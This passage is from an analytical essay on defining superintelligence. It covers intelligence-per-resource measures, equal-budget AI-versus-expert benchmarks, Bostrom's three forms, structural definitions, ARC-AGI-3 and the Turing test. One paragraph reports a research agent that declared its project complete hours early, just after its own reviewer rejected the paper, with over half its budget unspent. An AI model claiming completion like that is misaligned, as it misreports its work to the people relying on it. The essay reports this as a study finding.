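- ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ. Legg and Hutter derive this weight from complexity, but Goertzel lets the user choose it.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. Goals are now separate from environments.
- τ(T) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over the time-span T, and 0 if it doesn't.
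- V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal in that time.
- η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources in doing so. Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into this one number for simplicity.

Dividing inside the sum has the odd effect of giving an agent a higher score merely because its resource use is erratic. Suppose two agents are equally successful. One always uses 10 units, so the formula multiplies its success by 0.1. The other uses 1 unit half the time and 19 units the other half. It also averages 10 units, but the formula multiplies its success by (1 + 1/19) ÷ 2, or about 0.53, so it scores about five times as high.

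A more serious problem with any ratio of this kind is that it can fall when an agent uses more resources to get a better result, even though the agent is no less intelligent. Suppose an agent can get 10 bits of optimisation power from $1,000 and 14 bits from $1,000,000. Its ratio is 0.01 bits per dollar with the small budget and 0.000014 with the large one, about 700 times lower. An agent that spends one cent on setting a two-position switch correctly gets one bit, or 100 bits per dollar, which is higher than both figures.

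One could defend the ratio by counting only the resources a task needs. If an agent can solve a puzzle for $5, it can still solve it for $5 after someone gives it $1 million. This works for tasks that an agent either completes or fails, but not for designing an engine or running a company, where the task has no fixed end point and more money usually buys a somewhat better result.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the ratio as soon as Yudkowsky proposed it. Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "very naive". He gave the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. They have the same ratio, but the second is probably much better designed, because bits are logarithmic. An 80-bit target is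 about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one, and the second mind hit it with only twice the computing.

Yudkowsky did not think that production functions solved the problem either. They need a common unit for the inputs, and market prices provide one only because people have already valued those inputs. The prices in a human economy cannot be used to measure its intelligence, because a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently. He settled for ranking minds by "superior performance with the same resources", and accepted that this might leave some pairs of minds unranked.

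Legg and Hutter would leave resources out of the definition. They call adding a resource limit "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention the limit. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computation. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

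A machine can seemingly count as intelligent however many resources it uses. A machine that needed its own power station to design vaccines that no group of people could design would still be impressively intelligent. Where efficiency matters, the task can include it, for example as a deadline or a price limit. But whoever chooses the task then has to decide what resources to allow, and anyone who says that a machine is "better than people" still has to say what resources each had.

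### The same budget, and rankings that reverse

Comparing agents at the same budget avoids dividing anything. Call the agent in the dollar example A, and suppose that another agent, B, gets 8 bits from $1,000 and 20 bits from $1,000,000. A is better with the small budget and B with the large one. If one agent were ahead at every budget, we could reasonably call it better without qualification. Since neither is, we have to name the budget when we say which is better. Goertzel's alternative to his own formula leads to the same conclusion. It treats time, memory and energy as separate things to minimise alongside achieving the goal, so one agent clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on all of them.

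In November 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of complex AI research tasks. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), part of its annual AI Index, reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts outscored the AI systems two to one when both had 32 hours. Whether the AI systems did better or worse than the experts therefore depended on the time allowed.

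Extra time can also change which tasks a single system does best. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents write tasks that developers could use to train another model. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 overall with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. Its worst category at 45 minutes gained the most, and a category that had started in the middle finished first. The extra time helped mainly because a useful training task must be neither too easy nor too hard, and the agent could measure a draft's difficulty only by running the other model on it.

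*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is probably the most informative equal-budget comparison of 2026. It set eight new problems in AI research, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each researcher, human or machine, could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours within a total of 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers only designed experiments and interpreted results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for all of them, so that the test would not reward coding skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and measured each model against the best expert attempt.

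Their main measure compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same result. They take the weaker run's final score, find when the stronger run first reached it, and divide the weaker run's whole budget by that time. If an expert finishes at some score after 40 hours and a model reached it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's older model o1 averaged 0.07, meaning the experts needed about 7% of its computing budget to match its final score. Like bits per dollar, this measure is a ratio, but it is much safer because it divides hours by hours and holds the result fixed.

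Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, and the two measures give very different rates of progress. Since December 2025, the best models' computing multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration. Both figures can be right because many more hours late in a project may add only a little to the score, so a slightly better score can be equivalent to a lot of extra computing. A definition that requires a superintelligence to be "far" better than people needs to specify whether that means a much better result or the same result with far fewer resources.

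The 2024 pattern, in which AI started fast and people overtook it, has weakened but might still return at longer time budgets. Only 21% of runs by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, improved their chosen solution after the 30th hour of computing, compared with 43% of runs by Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest human experts still had some better habits, such as measuring how much results varied by chance and ignoring improvements smaller than that, which Fable 5.1 rarely did. The problems also came with quick and reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to estimate the drop confidently.

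Giving a machine and a person the same budget doesn't ensure that both will use it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check their remaining tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), computing and time at any point. Both finished with more than half of their token budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A tester can count the unspent budget as the agent's failure, or prompt the agent to continue and measure what it can do. The testers behind another benchmark, PostTrainBench, took the second approach with GPT-5.5.

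### Choosing which resource to equalise

Competitions usually give machines and people the same amount of time. A later edition of Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold-level score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit. The time limit doesn't restrict how much computing the system does in that time, or how much the computing costs.

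Comparing machines and people on equal budgets requires a price for human work. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates one by multiplying an expert's hourly rate by the time a question takes. For example, a well-prepared person needs about 12 minutes for a hard competition problem, so at about $50 an hour, each problem costs about $10. A machine that solves such problems for less is cheaper than the person.

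Theoretical physics shows how much depends on the choice. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. The problems are hard, though most extend known results by known methods. One is to calculate a quantity from black-hole physics in four dimensions, when the published calculation covers five. It took one of the physicists who had done the original work about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring specialities would take much longer, but they did not time people on the whole set.

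OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 problems right. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the specialists found that the errors were in their own solutions. No other model solved the one problem it missed, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve.

The comparison between Astra and the physicists looks quite different depending on the resource:

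- **Time.** Chandra and colleagues stopped most runs after eight hours, which is about an expert's working day. On time alone, Astra at least matches a specialist who needs the whole day.
- **Money.** The 50 problems cost $116.28 in tokens, or about $2.33 each, with no limit on spending. Jaffe and Sherburn price an expert's time at $119 an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day costs $952, about 400 times as much, and $2.33 pays for 70 seconds. No physicist could do one of these calculations in 70 seconds.
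- **Headcount.** The problems cover eleven areas, from fluid flow to particle physics, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. One Astra would beat any one person by a huge margin. A team with a specialist for every problem would be much closer, since such specialists wrote the problems.
- **Tools.** Without web search, Astra still got 46 right. Many of the problems depend on formulas from published papers, so a person without access to the literature could not even start some of them.
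- **Starting position.** Astra's score without the web suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature in training. One could call that an unfair head start, or compare it to a physicist's education. The expense of training a model is enormous, but the developer pays it once for every copy, while each physicist has to study from the beginning.

Comparing machines and people on equal energy would favour people far more. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while large AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. At equal power, a 200-megawatt data centre would have to compete with ten million brains. This comparison is biased against the machine, since people also need food, offices and heating, and a data centre serves many users at once. But it shows that a machine could be superhuman per dollar while being far below human level per watt.

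TasteVal gave models and experts the same chip time and clock time, but not the same amount of money. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert run cost $9,123, mostly for the expert's salary. With the same money, the model might have done even better. Jaffe and Sherburn also set no limit on the number of tokens models could generate, so longer reasoning didn't use up their chip time. They paid the experts to do 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the test, which made the starting positions slightly more equal.

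Even when the resource is money, the total depends on which costs are counted. In one run that *ComputeWise* (2026) describes, an AI agent doing machine-learning research used about $2 of tokens but tied up about $520 of chip time, so the token cost alone leaves out most of the total. Across eight leading models, only 52% of the chip time went into work that the answer needed. Astra's figure of $2.33 per problem is less misleading, because each run needed only a small ordinary computer besides the model.

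### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms that superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary from an online reading group, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is especially good at work that can be divided into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation.
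- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't. It need not be faster.

The reading group illustrates the difference between working faster and adding more people with the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and acts ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one person would.

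Which of these advantages count depends on which resource the comparison equalises. Speed counts fully if machines and people get the same clock time, but it doesn't count at all if they get the same amount of thinking, because a mind that runs ten times faster would then have to stop after a tenth of the time.

| Both sides get the same | Speed | Numbers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Counts | Count | Counts |
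| Clock time and headcount | Counts | Only better organisation counts | Counts |
| Thinking time for each mind | Doesn't count | Count | Counts |
| Total thinking time, added over all minds | Doesn't count | Only better organisation counts | Counts |
| Money | Counts if it is cheap | Count if copies are cheap | Counts if it is cheap |

The fourth rule can underrate a fast system, though it may seem the fairest because only better thinking can win. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A mind that thinks like an ordinary researcher, but a thousand times faster, could do a thousand years of research in a year and might use it to design a better mind. This system would score as merely human on a test that removed the advantage of speed. Clock time is the better choice for predicting what a system will be able to do to the world, because everyone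 else acts in clock time too.

Some critics object that a superintelligent machine would differ from a person only in its equipment. People usually list faster processing, more memory and the ability to make copies as the advantages of machines. On this view, a machine with these advantages still thinks in the same way as a person, just as a crane lifts in the same way as an arm but with more power. The critics add that people could eventually understand any idea, because an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time.

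We can separate a crane operator's skill from the crane by letting someone else use it. This is much harder with a mind that runs on a computer, because the equipment is part of the agent and nobody can lend a person faster neurons or a thousand copies of themselves. Genewein and colleagues list several such advantages of digital minds, including copies that keep everything the original has learned and the ability to share experience directly. People benefit from faster computers too, but Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately. The claim about explanations also depends on the learner having "enough" time. If an explanation would take 500 years, nobody would live to understand it, and the idea would count as out of reach in a comparison with a deadline.

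The objection is stronger when the aim is to find out why a system won. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a system which beats another by using far more computation has not necessarily found a better way to do research. It cites work on add-ons that give web-browsing agents extra skills and memory. The add-ons rarely helped once the plain agent was allowed the same number of tokens. Similarly, Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, sets the rules for counting resources in advance to stop "budget inflation from masquerading as capability". These rules are sensible for comparing designs, but they don't show that a system which wins by using more resources hasn't really won.

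### Ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts

For their ASI threshold, Genewein and colleagues compare a machine, on virtually all tasks, with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem. The experts have the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010, such as textbooks. The group is roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, and the organisers may recruit from the entire human population. If one brilliant person or a small team would do better than the full group, that result counts instead. An ASI would also have to be perhaps ten or more times faster, so it would have about a year to do what took the people ten.

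The 30,000 experts would do 300,000 years of work in total, which would cost about $71 billion at $119 an hour and 2,000 hours a year. Genewein and colleagues chose such a large group partly to avoid distinguishing individuals from collectives. They set no equivalent limit for the machine, which could use more money and energy than the people, and a single ASI could consist of millions of copies working in parallel. The threshold is therefore not an equal-resource comparison, because it fixes only the people's resources and requires only that the machine outperform them and be quicker.

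A system could try to reach the threshold through any of Bostrom's three forms. A single mind that worked like one expert would need to run at least 300,000 times faster to fit the same amount of work into a year. Alternatively, 300,000 copies running at human speed could do it, but only if the work could be divided perfectly. If a project took ten years because each step depended on the one before, adding copies wouldn't shorten it, so the system would also need speed or better ideas. Some steps, such as waiting for a clinical trial, might take just as long whether people or machines ran the project.

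Genewein and colleagues fixed the date at 2010 because the human baseline rises as technology improves, and AI now raises it too. According to Chandra and colleagues, even the few experts with the right background would have needed several days to solve the black-hole problem before modern AI agents existed. An expert working with such an agent can now solve it quickly and easily. If people may use the latest AI in the comparison, every improvement in the machine also helps them, and the machine may never get far ahead. TasteVal dealt with this by giving its experts an AI programmer but not letting them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

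Fixing the date keeps the threshold from changing and prevents the people from building an ASI of their own, but it also makes the comparison hypothetical. No one can assemble the group, and the real research fields of 2010 to 2020 are only a rough guide, because they were less well coordinated and adopted new tools from outside. Observers would have to estimate what the group would have achieved to judge whether a machine had passed. They could easily disagree about a modest success, but the estimate would matter much less if a system solved in months many problems on which whole fields had made little progress for decades.

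Genewein and colleagues rejected an alternative they call the "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference. This definition needs no fixed date because the people may use whatever technology they have, so the standard rises as their technology improves. That could also make the standard hard to meet, since people who amplify their abilities with AI might still have something to add long after a system had passed the 2010 threshold.

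They also reject it because of its name. Even if people could no longer improve a powerful system's thinking, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things people find useful and worthwhile. For example, a person who asks for a bridge adds nothing to the engineering but decides that there should be a bridge. Genewein and colleagues think it would be a mistake to call such people obsolete.

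## Definitions that posit an internal structure

Structural definitions of superintelligence, which specify what must be inside a system, are rare. Matthijs Maas's literature review, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It lists seven definitions of superintelligence, all based on performance. Only one of its roughly 20 definitions of AGI by task performance names a component that the system must contain. Maas groups the terms by whether they describe a system's form, the route to building it, its effect on society or its dangerous capabilities. Even the group on form includes Bostrom's definitions, which leave the design open. Most of the structural definitions are in the second group, which covers eleven possible routes to advanced AI, such as copying the brain or giving an AI a body to learn with.

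No structure on this list would by itself make a system superintelligent. A perfect copy of an average person's brain, running at normal speed, would have average human abilities. A definition with a structural requirement therefore also needs a performance requirement, and the question is whether the structural requirement improves the definition.

### Designs like and unlike the brain

Whole-brain emulation is software that models a brain's states and activity in fine detail. It is the extreme version of the biological route, which Bostrom thought surer. A definition of superintelligence that required it would exclude the less natural designs he thought might arrive sooner.

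Some writers used to reserve the label "strong superintelligence" for a mind whose architecture differs from the human brain's, and to call a superintelligence developed from humans, for example by emulation, "weak". The distinction is sensible because we know a lot about how people behave, so an emulation of a particular person would probably be easier to predict than a mind with no human ancestry.

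The labels "weak" and "strong" are misleading because "strong" suggests "more capable". If 100,000 copies of an emulated physicist worked together, each running a thousand times faster than a brain, they would count as a weak superintelligence. Yet they could probably solve many problems sooner than a strong one that was only somewhat better than the best experts. An emulation would also share most of the advantages of other digital minds, because it runs on a computer.

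It is also unclear how similar two architectures must be to count as the same. Artificial neural networks take some inspiration from real neurons, and engineers could gradually modify a brain emulation until it worked quite differently from any brain.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system that can understand and modify itself, so that each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. This fits with Good's intelligence explosion. If people can't design a superintelligence directly, a self-improving program may be the only way to get one, and the repeated improvements would explain why it ended up far above human level instead of just past it.

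But this argument is about how a superintelligence might arise. Suppose developers froze a system's program once it could outperform everyone at everything, including AI research. The system would still meet Good's definition, because it could design a better successor without changing itself. *A Definition of AGI* handles the idea more neatly by giving it a separate category, "Recursive AI", for systems that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. The category is defined by what a system achieves, and the paper treats it as a possible route to superintelligence rather than part of the definition.

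Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes a related criterion for a stage between narrow and general AI. A system meets it to the extent that it performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks without needing people to choose its hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings such as the number of layers in a neural network or how quickly it adjusts during training. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty of these choices, and accepts that every system still needs some.

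People can count hyperparameters, which makes this criterion easier to measure than "flexibility". Kriuk argues that larger models cover more tasks but remain rigid. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is still a transformer when a problem is better suited to a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of simple questions. But a transformer that can write and run programs can build a decision tree and use its answers.

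The criterion also makes a system's classification depend on its history. If a person chose the settings for one system and an automatic procedure chose the same settings for another, the two systems could be identical, but only the first would depend on human choices.

### One agent or many services

In many early arguments about superintelligence, the system is a single agent maximising one utility function. AIXI is a pure example. These arguments rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility. A very capable agent should come close to satisfying them, because it should waste few opportunities. But the theorem describes the agent's behaviour, not its internal structure, and it doesn't show that superhuman abilities have to belong to a single agent.

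In 2019, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an alternative, "comprehensive AI services", in which many AI systems each perform a bounded task. One of these tasks is developing new services, so AI technology improves across the network of systems instead of inside one program. Drexler did not rule out agents, but he did not consider them "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in *Concepts in advanced AI governance*).

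A health ministry that wanted a vaccine might use one service to model the virus, another to propose molecules and a third to plan the trials. If no service predicted side effects, the ministry could ask for a new one that did. Such a collection of services might eventually outperform people in virtually every field, even though no single service pursued anything beyond its own task.

A definition that required a single maximiser would exclude this collection, however much it could do for its users. A program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly would meet that requirement, because it maximises a simple utility function. Bostrom's performance definition fits better, since he allowed a network of computers and would probably count this collection if people could use it as readily as a single system.

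Drexler's proposal was also partly a prediction that developers would build separate specialised services. That prediction looks less accurate now that developers have put much of their effort into general models such as GPT-6 Astra. Even so, superintelligence could be reached through specialised services, so its definition shouldn't require a single agent.

### World models and the speed of learning

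Only one definition of AGI in Maas's list names a component. It requires a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict what will happen. The model must be "vastly more accurate" than a human's, at least in areas that matter when competing for resources, and must produce predictions about as fast as a person or faster. A system that can't anticipate consequences has to learn by trial and error, which is dangerous when running something like a nuclear reactor.

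But an observer could test the accuracy and speed of the predictions without knowing what produced them. The world model matters to the definition only if two systems could predict equally well when just one of them has a world model. In that case, someone would have to specify what counts as a world model.

Some of the best-known supporters of world models leave them out of their definition. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to exceed humans at any human task and can also learn other useful tasks. They measure it by how quickly an agent learns new skills. They argue that the list of possible skills is endless, so a definition based on what a system can already do leads to an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

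A machine that arrives knowing 1,000 trades but needs a year to learn another is at first far more useful than one that arrives knowing none but can learn any trade in a day. After three years, the first machine knows 1,003 trades and the second knows nearly 1,100, and the gap keeps growing. In a changing world, speed of learning may therefore be a better guide than current skills to what a system will be able to do. SAI also fits Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation, because a fast learner could produce a separate specialist for each job.

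The measure is less practical than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. They don't specify whether speed is measured in hours, examples or computation, and a system could be fast by one standard and slow by another. Testers would also have to choose which new tasks to use, which brings back the problem of an endless list. And a system that already outperformed everyone at every existing task, but learned new ones slowly, would score poorly even though it would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

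SAI is a performance definition, since testers can time how fast a system learns without examining how it works. Goldfeder and colleagues expressly say that it "doesn't dictate a specific architecture". Their preference for a certain kind of architecture is a separate bet about the best way to build SAI, and they argue for it as follows:

- A fast learner needs broad knowledge before it meets a new task. Labelled examples are often scarce, so it should use self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, for instance by predicting one part from the rest.
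- To succeed at a new task with little or no practice, it should be able to simulate the results of its actions. This requires a world model.
- The world model should predict a compact description of a situation instead of every pixel. A driver needs to know where a lorry will be in two seconds, but not how each leaf on the trees behind it will move.

Goldfeder and colleagues' approach and language models both use self-supervised learning. The disagreement is over whether systems that generate text one piece, or token, at a time can plan far enough ahead. They argue that errors build up as a model generates more. If each token has a probability *e* of containing an error that ruins the answer, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of being correct. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% for 10,000.

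The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Current models can check their work and backtrack, and GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 in theoretical physics suggest that they do this well. Compact world models may still prove better, especially for robots, but whether they do doesn't affect whether SAI is a good definition.

### Chollet's measure

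In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet similarly defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks were from that practice. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first has learned more efficiently. A chess program whose designers programmed in most of its skill shows little intelligence in this sense, however well it plays.

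Goldfeder and colleagues accept most of this. But they object to calling such intelligence "general", because people can't learn everything, and they disagree with Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress specifically against human intelligence.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has built tests based on this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the goal and plan a series of moves. The games avoid language and outside facts and rely only on "core knowledge", meaning basic notions such as what an object is. This limits the advantage a system gains from training on most of the internet.

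The score depends on how efficiently the player uses its actions compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard for each level is the median human player. About ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them beat it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

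Models improved on this test very quickly. Two of the leading models in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, the model scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

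With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The adapted harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9% is also Astra's score only if the adapted harness counts as part of Astra.

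The test measures only part of what Chollet's definition covers, because it counts actions in the game but not the vast amount of training before it. If that training counts as experience, Astra is a much less efficient learner than its score suggests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the foundation itself warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

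Chollet's measure, like SAI, doesn't require any particular design. Chollet has separately argued for systems that search for short programs to explain what they observe. Astra did something a little like this when it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, which ARC Prize calls "compact symbolic world models". This supports the view that world models help with unfamiliar tasks, but a general-purpose language model built these ones while it played. A definition that required a separate world-model component might exclude Astra, even though it built world models without one.

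### Ten faculties, tested one at a time

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, falls between the two kinds of definition. It divides human cognition into ten faculties, but tests each one by what a system can do. The faculties come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding mental tests that people tend to do well or badly on together. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

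Each faculty is worth ten percentage points, which the test divides among narrower abilities. Hearing, for example, has four points for transcribing speech, three for the quality of the system's voice, and one each for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds in words (one question is whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme). GPT-5 received all four points for transcription and two for its voice, but none for the other three abilities.

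| Faculty (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

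These scores are out of date. The definition's official page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, also used the old figures. It is a pity that later models are missing, because the gaps in reasoning and memory are the ones most worth checking.

The definition is partly structural, as its treatment of "capability contortions" shows. Hendrycks and colleagues use this term for cases where a system uses a strength to make up for a missing faculty. A model that can't form lasting memories may reread a huge record of earlier work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds give a false impression of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation and works badly when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

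This is a good reason to test for memory over weeks. But if a system passed every such test by using well-organised notes, its method would no longer be a reason to mark it down, just as we still say a doctor knows a patient if she consults a file. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that graders have discretion over the memory conditions, and that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on prompting. The result may depend on those choices.

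The total also depends on the weights. Leaving out vision, hearing and speed would raise GPT-5's score to 63% of the remaining points. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but taking the weakest faculty as the score would give both models zero. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be unable to form long-term memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

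A machine that couldn't hear could score at most 90%, even if it outperformed every scientist alive. Most well-educated people would also fall short of 100%, because a full score requires mastery of everything on the test. At the top of its scale, the test can't distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence. GPT-5 already received the full 10% for mathematics, so a far better mathematician would score the same. To define superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues adopt Bostrom's performance definition.

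### Intelligence, generality and autonomy

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* identifies three properties that are especially risky in combination: intelligence (competence at mental tasks), generality (the range of those tasks), and autonomy (acting without human direction). A protein-folding program can be extremely competent without being general, and a chatbot can be general while doing little on its own. Aguirre calls systems that are high in all three "full" AGI. His standard, set out in the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, is performing roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level, which is much stricter than the usual meaning of human-level AI.

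Intelligence and generality are matters of performance. Autonomy is partly a matter of performance too, because a system that can finish a long project without help has an ability that others lack. But autonomy also depends on what people allow. If an operator has to approve each action, the same model is less autonomous but just as capable. Aguirre wants to separate dangerous systems from useful tools, so it makes sense to look at how people have set a system up.

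Requiring autonomy for superintelligence would exclude a machine that could answer any scientific question better than every expert but acted only on request. Aguirre doesn't list autonomy in his entry for superintelligence, which describes a system that outperforms even collective human expertise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to requiring it. The paper defines ASI as surpassing people in virtually all domains and adds that it "can potentially set its own goals". The word "potentially" makes this criterion hard to apply, since a developer could probably connect almost any capable model to a program that prompted it to choose a goal.

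### Understanding and consciousness

Some definitions require a system to have a mind. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally understand things. Others use the phrase for machines that really think instead of simulating thought. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* records a third use, which concerns only performance and covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. The term "strong AI" has become less popular, and it is unrelated to "strong superintelligence".

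The best practical reason to require understanding is that a system without it might succeed only on problems like those it had seen before. A student who has memorised a proof without understanding it may be unable to adapt it when one assumption changes. But this is a failure of performance, and we can test for it by changing the assumption. If a system coped with every change, requiring understanding would have to mean requiring something beyond performance, as it does in Searle's Chinese room argument that a program could seem fluent in a language while understanding none of it.

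Consciousness is even harder to use as a requirement. Ordinary people are already conscious, so requiring it would not help distinguish a superintelligence from them, and it could exclude a machine that outperformed everyone. Goldfeder and colleagues leave subjective experience out of their classification of definitions because they know of no test that could show it was missing. If the definition required consciousness, two people could agree on everything a machine can do and still be unable to settle whether it is superintelligent.

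## Thought experiments that separate performance from structure

In people, good results and intelligent methods usually go together. Philosophers have invented cases where one occurs without the other, and some real institutions get superhuman results in ways that hardly anyone would call superintelligent. The two kinds of definition disagree about these cases. The performance definition used here is Bostrom's from 2014, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The structural definition adds that the results must come from a single agent that reasons about its tasks and understands them. Nobody has proposed exactly this combination, but it combines several requirements that people have wanted to add.

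### Judging by conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Typing hides appearance and voice, because Turing did not want physical differences to count against either the machine or the person.

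The test places almost no restriction on how the machine works. Turing wanted to admit machines that engineers had built by trial and error and could not explain. He did limit the game to digital computers, because engineers might otherwise grow a complete person from a single skin cell and enter that person as a machine, but he did not make being a digital computer a requirement for thinking.

Turing thought that passing his test was enough to count a machine as thinking, but he didn't think it was necessary. A machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

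The Turing test is a poor way to detect superintelligence, because a superintelligence could pass only by concealing most of what it could do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that instantly gave the correct total would lose the game.

Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He also expected that people would by then talk of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them. Chatbots can now converse for much longer than five minutes, but people still argue about whether these programs think.

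### A table of every possible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass Turing's test without thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956. In Block's version, programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

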